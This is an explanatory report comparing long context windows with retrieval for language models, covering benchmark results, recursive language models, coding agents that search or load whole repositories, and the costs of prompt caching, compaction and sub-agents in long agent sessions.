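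The test with eleven papers is the smallest. The part that used the leading models had 38 answerable questions, so a 13-point gap is about five questions. The test does show a specific weakness of searching in chunks. Each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title, and a paragraph from the middle of a paper usually contains neither. Models with search declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% for models that had all eleven papers. Banerjee and colleagues also report larger gaps on the news articles, but there the model without search received a smaller set of articles that always included the right ones, while the search had to cover all 609. Those gaps are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

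### Learning a language from a book

Sometimes the user wants the model to learn from a text, not just find things in it. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes a test in which the model was given a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. With the book in its context, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

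A follow-up, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), tested the book's example sentences, which are printed with English translations, separately from its explanations of grammar. Nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. In one sample translation into English, a model given only those sentences correctly wrote "two", which the same model missed when it had the whole book. The researchers didn't speak Kalamang, so they could examine only the translations into English by hand.

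This weakens the experiment as an argument for long windows. The model learned from its context, but mostly from examples, with little sign that it applied the rules. Examples are easy to search, so a program could pick out the sentences that share words with the one to translate and leave out the rest of the book.

### Recursive language models

The question about complaints in the case file needs every letter, but the model doesn't have to read them all at once. In Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models, software stores the text outside the context, as a variable in a Python session, and tells the model only the text's length and opening. The model then writes code that can print parts of the text, search it, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of the model. The software runs the code and returns a shortened version of the output, and the model writes more code until it has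 an answer.

For the complaints, the program could loop over the 2,000 letters, ask a small model whether each one complains about late payment, and add up the answers. The small model would read every token, but in pieces of 500. With full attention in the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations, reading the letters separately takes about a tenth of the operations of reading the whole file at once.

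Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the pieces. On questions about bundles of 1,000 documents, which were far too long for the window, the recursive model answered 91.3% correctly at an average cost of $0.99 a question. An agent with keyword search scored 51.0% for $0.71, and one that summarized the documents as it read scored 70.5% for $0.57. Reading a whole bundle would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, even at GPT-5 mini's price.

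A second test, OOLONG, resembles the question about complaints. The model has to classify each question in a long list by type and compare how often the types occur. At 131,000 tokens, plain GPT-5 scored 44.0 for $0.14 and the recursive version scored 56.0 for $0.43. When the answer depended on pairs of entries, plain GPT-5 scored almost nothing at only 32,000 tokens, while the recursive version scored 58.0. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of plain GPT-5, but costs varied widely, and a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

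Most of the benefit on very long inputs seems to come from keeping the text outside the context, and less from the recursion. In the same tests, a recursive model that couldn't call copies of itself still got 88.0% on the 1,000-document bundles, and an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file got 94.0%. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, where GPT-5 got 89.7% on the bundles without calls to copies and 86.0% with them. They gained more by having the model write eight programs and choosing among them by how well the answers agreed, how confident the model said it was and how long it reasoned. This raised the OOLONG score from 53.0 to 60.7, even without calls to copies.

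They also found that recursion often made results worse when the text fit in the window. Wang (2026) saw the same effect in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a small replication with 20 questions per test. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG when it read the text directly and 60.0 as a recursive model. On a simple lookup, recursion lowered DeepSeek v3.2's score from 100% to 85% and raised its average time per question from 3.6 seconds to 89. Wang reports that DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from 0 to 42.1 with recursion, but the zero came from answers in the wrong format, so it is weak evidence of how well the model reads.

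*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) describes a later variant that starts the model afresh several times and passes intermediate results from each run to the next. The variant raised GPT-5 mini's scores by 5 to 24 points on four tests. On the three tests with full cost figures, each task cost about two to two and a half times as much.

### The case for each

A model that reads the whole document doesn't depend on a search, which can fail without anyone noticing. The lawyer who asks about the roof gets a fluent answer whether or not the search found the clause, and can't tell from the answer that a passage is missing. A model given the whole file also sees the headings, dates and authors that are lost when the file is split into chunks.

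The best reply is that a model given the whole document still has to find the right passage, using attention instead of search. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested this on older models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. When a question described a passage without sharing any words with it, the models found the passage 95% of the time if it was close to the question, but at most 16% of the time if it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens away. At long range, those models were doing something close to keyword search, and they might have missed the same contract clause that the embeddings missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on novels suggest that stronger models do better, but a model that accepts long inputs can't always find the right passage in them.

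Retrieval is cheaper than a long window and works on collections too large for any window to hold. It can add new documents without reprocessing the old ones, and it shows the user which passages the model saw. The 2025 review *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* concludes that retrieval suits questions whose evidence is in a few places, provided the search is accurate, while long context suits questions whose evidence is spread across many documents.

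Defenders of long windows can answer that both advantages of search are shrinking. Caching removes much of the computation for repeated questions about the same text, and models can take longer inputs than before. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) ran models on inputs of up to ten million tokens, longer than the 10,000-page case file, and included a test of connecting facts across scientific papers. But a company with a hundred such files will still need some form of search.

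Many systems can either search a document or read it in full. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) has the model choose a method before it sees the full text, based on the type of question and document, whether the evidence is likely to be concentrated or scattered, and whether the document fits the window. The model is instructed to read everything only if the document fits and the question needs material from across its sections, and otherwise to search. Hamilton and colleagues similarly suggest searching by default and using the full text for harder questions. The difficulty is recognizing which questions need the full text. "How many letters complain?" obviously does, but nothing in "Does the owner have to pay for the new roof?" suggests that the answer depends on a clause about variations.

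## Should a coding model read the whole codebase?

Coding tools can either put the whole codebase in the model's context or let the model search for the parts it needs, and in 2026 most rely on search. Code is easier to search than letters and contracts because programs refer to things by exact name. A search for the function name `shipping_cost`, for example, finds most of the places that use it. But there is also a strong case for long context windows, because a small mistake can break a program, and the line the model needed to see to avoid it may be in any of several thousand files.

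### How large are codebases?

*100M Token Context Windows* (2024), by the startup Magic, equates 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines of code, or ten tokens a line. *Beyond 100K Tokens*, by the business software company Salesforce, counts a service of 3,000 lines as 10,000 tokens, or only about three tokens a line. At four characters per token, that is about 13 characters a line, which is shorter than most lines of real code. Ten tokens would be 40 characters, which is closer, so the table below uses ten. Its first four rows are Salesforce's examples.

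| Codebase | Lines | Tokens | Fits in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Python service | 3,000 | 30,000 | yes |
| Medium web application | 30,000 | 300,000 | yes |
| Complex system of many services | 150,000 | 1.5 million | no |
| Large company's codebase | 300,000 | 3 million | no |
| Linux kernel | about 40 million | 400 million | no |

A window of a million tokens holds about 100,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in early 2025, including comments and blank lines, and would fill about 400 such windows.

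*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 98% of the repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, fit in two million tokens. A repository is a project's complete set of files. Well-known projects are often much larger. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and only 21% of them come from a repository that fits in two million tokens. Removing comments, documentation, tests and files in other languages raises this to 85%, but some of the removed material explains how the code should behave.

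### Why an edit can depend on distant files

A function's definition, the code that calls it, its tests and the project's conventions are often in different files. Suppose an online shop has these three:

```python
# pricing.py
def shipping_cost(kilos):
    return 4 + 2 * kilos        # euros

# checkout.py
total = goods + shipping_cost(kilos)

# refunds.py
refund = getattr(pricing, kind + "_cost")(kilos)
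```

A developer asks a model to make `shipping_cost` return cents, to avoid rounding errors. The model is given only `pricing.py` and correctly changes the formula to `400 + 200 * kilos`. But `checkout.py` still treats the result as euros, so the program overcharges customers without showing an error message. For 50 euros of goods in a three-kilo parcel, a customer used to pay 50 + 10 = 60 euros and now pays 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 euros.

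A search for `shipping_cost` would find `checkout.py` but miss `refunds.py`, which builds the function's name at runtime. It joins "shipping" and "_cost", then looks up the function with `getattr`. The shop would refund 1,000 euros for the same parcel instead of 10. A model with all three files in its context could notice this, as could a model that searched for `_cost` or ran a test of the refund code, if the project had one.

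Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?*, give a real example of a missing definition. A program that shortens code to save tokens had removed the definition of the class `SingleCellSelection`. When the model then had to write a line that created an object of that class, it used a different class, `SelectCellCommand`.

### Loading the repository or searching it

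To load a repository, software joins its files into one long prompt, labels each with its path, and adds the bug report and a request for a fix. Jiang and colleagues built such a system around Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro. If the code was too long for the context window, the software showed the model the folder structure and the bug report, asked it to rank the files by relevance, and added files in that order until the window was full. The model copied out the relevant code, reasoned about the bug, and wrote its edits as pairs of old and new text. The system generated eight possible fixes for each bug, tested them, discarded those that failed, and chose among the rest by majority vote.

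An agent that searches starts with the bug report and perhaps a list of the project's files. It runs a command such as grep to find a name from the report, opens the file, looks for other code that uses the same function, and makes an edit. It then runs the tests, reads any errors and tries again. Only the text these commands return enters the context, but it builds up over a long session. Jiang and colleagues report that sessions of CodeAct, an open-source coding agent, averaged about 78,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified.

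### What coding tools do in 2026

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026) describes two dominant approaches to searching a repository. In the first, the agent searches a prebuilt index of the repository's embeddings by meaning. In the second, which Aktas calls the preferred design in many coding agents, the main agent sends a second agent, called a subagent, to explore the code with word search. The subagent works in its own context and returns only a short result, which keeps the main agent's context small. Many tools combine methods, and *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) lists indexes, maps of the repository, word search and direct file reads among them.

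Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads a file of project notes at the start and finds other files by name and word search when it needs them. Anthropic explained in a 2025 essay on managing an agent's context that it chose this approach partly because an index goes out of date as the code changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published a post on "dynamic context discovery" in January 2026. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the post as evidence for keeping temporary material in files instead of in the agent's context.

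The popular design may not be the most accurate. Aktas found that index search answered 65.2% of questions about repositories correctly, while subagents with word search answered 46.2%. Index search also cost less than half as much per correct answer. The largest group of subagent failures, 41.8%, happened when the two agents passed information to each other, and these usually ended in a confident wrong answer. Those failures reflect a weakness of splitting the work more than of word search itself. *ContextBench* (2026) compared a simple agent using ordinary shell commands with four more elaborate systems, including one with embedding search and one that maps links between parts of the code. The elaborate systems often did worse at finding the code needed for a fix.

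### Does it help to put more code in the context?

When Jiang and colleagues gave the same model to different systems, loading the repository did slightly better than searching. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified bugs that each system fixed:

| Model | Whole repository | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |

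Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps to find the relevant code, edit it and check the result. The comparison with CodeAct is biased toward loading the codebase, because the loading system chose among eight fixes while CodeAct submitted one. CodeAct also reached 58.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a better coding model whose context window was too small for most of these repositories. Loading cost about $2.60 per bug, against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.

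Agents have improved since then. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% on the same test for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that gain comes from stronger models, so it doesn't show that searching a codebase works better than loading all of it.

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length more directly. One part has 443 multiple-choice questions about Python projects, and the model gets the entire repository. The other has 600 bugs, 100 at each of six input lengths. For each bug, the model gets the files it has to change plus enough random files from the same project to reach the target length. A fix counts only if the project's tests pass.

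| Model | Task | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Questions | 75.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| | Bugs | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions | 65.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 66.6 | | |
| | Bugs | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | | |
| GPT-4.1 | Questions | 72.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| | Bugs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

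*Percentages of questions answered correctly and of bugs fixed.*

The question scores barely change with length, but this is weak evidence that the models read the code well. Rando and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the repository, but in *Seeing Is Coding* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 got 81.5% right without seeing any code, probably because it had learned about these projects in training.

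The bug scores fall sharply for two of the models. The bugs differ at each length, so harder bugs may explain part of the fall, but a drop from 29% to 3% is probably too large for that alone. GPT-4.1 seems to have a different problem, since it failed almost as often at 32,000 tokens as at a million. The benchmark asks for fixes in a format that includes line numbers, which models often get wrong. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, tried nine fixes that a model had written in this kind of format, and seven couldn't be applied to the code.

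The same problem affects the results in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed 31% of 100 bugs as an agent, in sessions that mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. When it had to answer in one step from 64,000 tokens of code that included every file it needed, it fixed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B, another small model, fixed 7% in the same test. Many of the failed fixes had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. An agent can notice and correct such errors, so the experiment shows the value of working in steps more clearly than the harm of long inputs.

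Sam-Bodden avoided the formatting problem by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write old and new text, which a program turned into a fix. The test used 70 bugs from SWE-bench Verified that each required changes in at least two files. The model always got code from the right files, in one of three forms:

| Code in the context | Average tokens | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 |
| Only the parts to edit, plus some surrounding code | 6,876 | 25 |
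| The same, plus outlines of the rest of the files | 8,629 | 23 |

The shorter versions did at least as well with about a quarter to a third of the tokens. Running the second version again changed the result for six of the 70 bugs, so the differences between the scores could be due to chance. The shorter versions also showed the model where to make the edit. Real tools don't have that information, and finding the right place is much of an agent's work. Replacing the code with a summary worked badly. Of 45 questions about how classes behave, the model answered 27 correctly from the source code and four from summaries.

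Agents seem to cope better with large projects in *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025), a Salesforce benchmark, but its results are hard to interpret. It builds on Qiu, Liu and colleagues' *LoCoBench* (2025), which used software to generate 1,000 projects and 8,000 tasks labeled from 10,000 to a million tokens. *LoCoBench-Agent* gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, search and editing tools for these tasks. Their comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every length.

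In most runs, however, the agent began with only a README file and a list of files, so the stated length is the size of the project, not the amount the model read. The largest project has 41,000 lines, or about 410,000 tokens at ten a line, so the labels near a million tokens are doubtful. The scores are also indirect, since none of them measures whether the finished program passes its tests. One, for example, is the share of available tools that the agent used multiplied by the share of its tool calls that worked.

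In *WitnessGym* (2026), agents had to write a test that exposes a known bug. The benchmark varied the length of the execution context, the steps a program goes through on the way to the bug, while keeping the type of bug the same. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded in 80% of the cases with short contexts and 52% of those with long ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell by 36 points. The agents could search the code freely, but even after finding the right files, they still had to work out which setup and calls lead to the failure.

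These experiments suggest that a model fixing a specific bug should search first and read the relevant code closely, even when the whole repository would fit in the context window. Loading all of it makes the most sense for a small project, or for a question that concerns many files at once, such as whether every part of the shop handles prices in the same unit.

### Code as compressed images

Some researchers have tried to fit more code into a context window by giving it to the model as images, since a smaller image has fewer patches and so takes fewer tokens. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, code that takes about 110 tokens as text takes 27 as a reduced image and is still readable.

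Eightfold compression would turn a million tokens into 125,000. With full attention in the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations, prefill would then take about 38 times fewer operations, not counting the work of converting the images.

Shi and colleagues tested seven models on four tasks. For questions about code, they wrote a new set based on projects created after August 2025, so that models were less likely to know the answers from training. These are some of the scores:

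| Model | No code | Text | Image, same number of tokens | Image, one eighth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.3 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 37.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.6 | 84.0 | 58.1 | 49.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro lost no performance, but at the strongest compression the other three models did little better than with no code at all. When the models had to copy out the code from the images, the errors grew with compression, from single tokens to whole lines and finally whole blocks. The passages for the questions averaged only about 1,300 tokens, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method works for entire repositories.

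Zhong and colleagues tested much longer inputs, using LongCodeBench questions. With a million tokens of code, an 8-billion-parameter model that read the code as images, compressed about eightfold, answered 72% correctly. A text model of similar size scored 64% on code that another program had cut to a third of its length. At 512,000 tokens, the image model scored 66% and the text model 74%. Each comparison used 50 questions or fewer, and some of the questions may be answerable without the code. Preparing a million tokens took about 70 seconds for the images and more than four hours for the shortened text.

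Models that read code as images do worse when every character matters. In a test of completing code in long files, the model reading images reproduced the missing code exactly in one of the 48 longest examples, compared with four for shortened text. A misread bracket or digit can break a program, even if the model understands what the code is for. *CodeShrink* (2026) describes a later method that adapts the compression to the code and wastes fewer tokens on layout.

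### Magic's 100-million-token model

In August 2024, Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a 100-million-token window, 25 times as long as the one Subquadratic released in December 2026. Magic estimated that this window holds about 10 million lines of code, a quarter of the Linux kernel, or 750 novels. It also said that for each token the model writes, its method takes about a thousandth of the computation that attention takes in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

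Magic also calculated that the Llama model would need 638 H100 GPUs to store the KV cache of one user with 100 million tokens. The cache formula used earlier gives about 52 TB, or 645 GPUs with 80 GB each, so Magic's figure is about right. Magic claimed that LTM-2-mini needed only a small fraction of one GPU's memory, but didn't explain the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

Magic's evidence that its model could use such a long context came from HashHop, a test the company designed. As The Decoder reported, the model is given many pairs of random character strings and has to complete a chosen pair. Harder versions require it to follow a chain from one pair to the next, or to skip steps. The published scores were between 85% and 100%. Because the strings are random, the model can't guess from meaning, so HashHop is a strict test of lookup. But it is weak evidence that a model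 can understand ten million lines of code.

Magic said in 2024 that it was training a larger model, LTM-2. More than two years later, the *Magic* entry in the model directory LLM Reference still lists LTM-2-mini as the company's latest model and describes it as a research prototype that Magic hasn't released. Developers outside the company therefore can't test LTM-2-mini on real code.

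## Why do AI agents build up long histories, and what does rereading them cost?

An agent's context grows as it searches a codebase, even if it opens only a few files at a time, because every search result, file and test report stays in the context. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so after each step the software that runs the agent adds the latest events to the history and sends it all again. In a 200-step session, the model receives the opening instructions 200 times.

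### One session, turn by turn

A turn here means one call to the model, together with the results of any tools the model uses. In the example of the online shop whose `shipping_cost` function has to return cents instead of euros, the session starts with the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the developer's request. These total 10,000 tokens, an invented figure like the other token counts below.

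| Turn | Tokens read | What the model writes | Tokens | What comes back | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Reasoning and a search for `shipping_cost` | 200 | Matching lines | 300 |
| 2 | 10,500 | A command to open `checkout.py` | 200 | The file | 3,000 |
| 3 | 13,700 | Edits to `pricing.py` and `checkout.py` | 500 | Confirmation | 100 |
| 4 | 14,300 | A command to run the tests | 100 | A report with one failed refund test | 2,000 |
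| 5 | 16,400 | Reasoning and a search for `_cost` | 200 | The line in `refunds.py` | 400 |
| 6 | 17,000 | An edit to `refunds.py` | 400 | The changed part of the file | 600 |
| 7 | 18,000 | A command to run the tests again | 100 | A report with no failures | 1,500 |
| 8 | 19,600 | A summary for the developer | 200 | | |

The finished history is 19,800 tokens long. Over the eight turns, the model read 119,500 tokens, six times that length, and wrote 1,900, so it read 63 tokens for each one it wrote. Tool results added four times as much text as the model did.

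### How long real sessions get

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded the daily work of 43 developers with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median session had 25 tool calls, the average was 101, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that developers agreed to publish, averages about 110 tool calls per session. *AgentLogs* (2026) found an average of 45.6 tool calls, most of them file operations and shell commands, for agents that run on GitHub's own service.

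At the median turn in Zhu and colleagues' data, the model read about 119,000 tokens from earlier in the session and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Over all sessions it read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or 294 read for each one written. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company where Claude Code sent about 480,000 tokens per request and the model read some 760 tokens for each one it wrote. These figures come from heavy users. Zhu and colleagues studied their own research group's work, and the people who publish their sessions are early adopters. But in *CacheWise* (2026), coding agents had a ratio of input to output about 21 times that of chatbots, a difference too large for heavy use to explain.

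Agents outside programming build up histories too. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's office products. The median session in Deep Research, an agent that answers a question by searching a company's documents, had 13 calls, compared with three in the chat product. The software issued 89% of the Deep Research calls without a new message from the user. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens at the start to 68,000 by the thirtieth call.

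The longest sessions run for days, and Anthropic's page on *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for that long. The experiments in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) took two Claude Code sessions, of 2,222 and 1,388 turns, in which the model read 1.66 billion tokens in total, or about 460,000 per turn.

### The rereading formula

Suppose that every turn adds *a* tokens to the history. The model reads *a* tokens on turn 1, 2*a* on turn 2, and *T* × *a* on turn *T*. The total is

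tokens read = a × (1 + 2 + … + T) = a × T(T + 1)/2.

Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens read, and the comparisons in full attention grow in the same way.

After 200 turns of 2,500 tokens each, an agent's history is 500,000 tokens long, half the usual context window in late 2026. Because the model rereads the history at every turn, it reads 2,500 × 200 × 201/2 = 50.25 million tokens in total. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so the reading costs $402, not counting the output.

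Nobody has to pay that in practice, because nearly all of this input repeats the previous request. If the service keeps the KV cache from one turn to the next, it can charge less for the repeated part. On turn *t*, the cache already holds (*t* − 1) × *a* tokens, and the model only has to process and add *a* more. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $0.20 per million tokens for reading from Fable 5.2's cache and $10 per million for writing to it.

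| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the cache, once each | 500,000 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Read from the cache | 49.75 million | $0.20 | $9.95 |
| Total | 50.25 million | | $14.95 |

Caching makes the session 27 times cheaper, but the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns. At 400 turns, the history would fill a million-token context window, and the session would cost $10.00 in cache writes and $39.90 in cache reads.

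A turn that adds 2,500 tokens is fairly large. In Zhu and colleagues' data, turns that lengthened the context added about 1,800 tokens on average. At that rate, 200 turns would end at 360,000 tokens, and every figure in the table would be 28% lower.

Rereading accounted for 59.5% of the total cost of those sessions, compared with 29.2% for new input and 11.2% for output. At the time, a cached read cost a tenth of the input price. Fable 5.2's cached reads cost a fortieth. At that ratio, with the other price ratios unchanged, rereading would have accounted for about 27% of the cost of the same sessions. At Fable 5.2's prices, rereading costs more than reading everything the first time only after about 100 turns, compared with 26 turns when cached reads cost a tenth.

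### What a prompt cache stores

The discount reflects a saving in computation. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations, reading 500,000 tokens once takes 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. With a saved KV cache, the 200 turns together take about the same number, because the model processes each token only once. Without the cache, 200 separate prefills take 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, 73 times as many.

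A prompt cache stores the keys and values of a text, as OpenAI explains in its documentation, and a new request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same tokens. This is because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer before it. If a user changes "Rivers burst their banks" to "Robbers burst their banks", the first layer brings different information into "burst", "their" and "banks", so these words have different keys and values from the second layer on, although the words themselves are the same. A change anywhere in the text therefore makes the stored keys and values wrong for everything after it, while those before it remain valid.

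Developers therefore put stable text first. Anthropic's service orders its input as tool descriptions, then standing instructions, then messages, so changing one tool description invalidates the entire cache. Putting the current time at the top of the instructions does the same on every request. In the 200-turn session, the developer would then pay the write price for all 50.25 million tokens, or $502.50, which is more than the session would cost without caching. Anthropic and OpenAI now let developers add tools partway through a session by appending them to the end.

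The main providers charge these multiples of their ordinary input price:

| Model | Writing to the cache | Reading from it | Discount on reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 (5 minutes) or 2 (1 hour) | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.25 (5 minutes) or 2 (1 hour) | 0.05 | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.25 (30 minutes) or 2.5 (12 hours) | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
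| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 0.033 | 97% |

DeepSeek's figures follow from the prices in its *Models & Pricing*. Discounts on cached input have grown a lot since 2024, when OpenAI introduced caching at 50% off. OpenAI calculates that when cached reads cost a tenth of the normal input price, using a text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as reading it once without caching, instead of ten times as much. A single reuse is enough to recover the extra cost of writing the text to the cache.

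The times in the table are how long the cache lasts. Anthropic's five minutes restart at no charge each time a request uses the text. They count from the start of the request, so if an answer takes four minutes to write, the user has about one minute to reply. OpenAI's 30 minutes and 12 hours are minimums. Google Cloud keeps automatic caches for at most 24 hours and usually deletes them sooner. Developers can also choose how long Google keeps a text, which for Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.50 per million tokens per hour.

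### What happens when the user takes a break

Agents rarely lose the cache while they are working, because most tools finish in seconds. Users read, think and go to lunch. In Zhu and colleagues' data, waiting for a person took up 92.3% of all session time, and the services found 97.5% of the input in the cache after a tool result but only 84.4% after a message from the user. *TokTier* (2026) breaks the same data down by the length of the pause:

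| Pause before the turn | Share of the input still in the cache |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 96% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 93% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 70% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 58% |
| Over an hour | 17% |

A developer who returns to the 500,000-token session after the cache has expired pays $5.00 to write it to the cache again, instead of 10 cents to read it. Using the one-hour cache throughout would add $3.00 to the session, so it saves money if it prevents even one such rewrite near the end. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the sessions they studied would have cost at most 12.8% less if the cache had never expired while a user paused.

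Providers don't keep every cache for hours because caches take up so much memory. In the 70-billion-parameter model, half a million tokens take 164 GB, more than half of a Rubin GPU's memory. Assuming the same cache size per token, Arya and colleagues estimated that all of Deep Research's open sessions would take 502 TB at the busiest moment. That would fill about 1,700 Rubin GPUs, though the models were working on these sessions only 5.6% of the time. Dropping any cache that had been idle for an hour cut the total to 141 TB and raised the share of calls that had to process their context again only from 4.07% to 4.53%. Services can also move idle caches to cheaper storage.

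A request can miss the cache even without a pause, because a cache is stored on particular machines. When the next call in a Deep Research session went to a different group of machines in the same region, the share of the context found in the cache fell from 89% to 29%.

Caching also doesn't speed up decoding, because the model still reads the whole cache for each token it writes. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Codex wrote about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 tokens in context and about 55 with 185,000, not counting the wait for the first token.

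### Compaction

An agent that works for days eventually fills any context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a shorter summary. AWS's *Compaction* describes a version for Claude models that starts when the input exceeds a limit set by the developer. The model summarizes the conversation, and the service continues from the summary and drops the earlier messages from later requests. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. Compaction was more common in Codex, which had a shorter window. In 86.5% of cases, it happened in the middle of a task, with no user message to prompt it.

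Compaction saves much less money when the history is cached. If the agent in the 200-turn session compacts once, after turn 100, it replaces a 250,000-token history with a summary of 10,000 tokens. Each half of the session then costs $4.98 for cache writes and reads. Producing the summary costs about 45 cents, and keeping it in the history for the second half costs about 30 cents. The total is roughly $10.70, compared with $14.95 for keeping the full history. At full price without caching, the same compaction would have saved about $190.

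A second reason, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, is that a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows. The tests by Sam-Bodden and by Zhang and colleagues support this only in part. Leaving out irrelevant code did not harm bug fixing, but models that worked from summaries answered fewer questions correctly than models that could read the original text.

A summary is therefore a poor substitute for text the agent will need again, and the agent has to decide what to leave out before it knows what it will need. In the shop example, a summary might include "updated `shipping_cost` and its callers" but omit that the refund code builds function names at runtime. If the developer later asks for the same change to another function, the agent may miss `refunds.py` again. None of these tests compared long agent sessions with and without compaction, so they give only a rough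 idea of what compaction loses there.

Agents can also delete only the old tool results from their history. Anthropic's guide to context tools recommends this for results that the agent can fetch again, such as a file it has read, while leaving a record that the call took place. But the deletion changes the prefix, so Anthropic advises clearing a large amount at once. If an agent clears 100,000 tokens that have 300,000 tokens of later history behind them, writing those 300,000 again at Fable 5.2's prices costs $2.94 more than reading them would have. The shorter context saves 2 cents a turn, so the deletion pays for itself after 147 turns. With reads this cheap, the better reasons for clearing are to make room in the window and to keep the model's attention on relevant text.

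### Notes and sub-agents

Notes avoid some of the losses of a summary, because the agent writes them while it still has the details and can open them when needed. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model creates and edits files in a folder that persists between sessions, and checks the folder before it starts a task. The files stay on the developer's own systems and add nothing to the model's input until it reads them. Claude Code combines compaction with two such memory systems. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a developer who used written project notes and agents that each specialized in one part of the project, over 283 sessions in 70 days. Like summaries, notes can still miss a fact if the agent doesn't recognize its importance when it sees it.

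Sub-agents, such as those that search code for a main agent, shorten histories because each starts with a nearly empty context and sends back only a short report. Rereading grows with the square of a session's length, so splitting a long session into several short ones reduces the total. Four sub-agents of 50 turns each write the same 500,000 tokens to the cache as one agent of 200 turns, for $5.00, but they read only 12.25 million tokens, for $2.45, instead of 49.75 million. The whole job costs about half as much, not counting the reports and the instructions that each sub-agent needs.

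Sub-agents and compaction were both common in one heavy user's records, described in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026). Of 857 Claude Code sessions over about four months, 567 were run by sub-agents and 154 were continuations after a compaction. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. But handovers between agents caused the largest group of failures in Aktas's test of code search.

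### Could an agent learn on the job from a very long context?

Summaries and notes help agents cope with a context window that is too small. Epoch AI argued in its 2025 essay on long contexts that much larger windows could also let a model keep learning after training. A new employee improves over months by remembering mistakes, colleagues' habits and what has been tried before. A model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, but it can learn from examples in its context, so it might improve in a similar way if the context held months of work.

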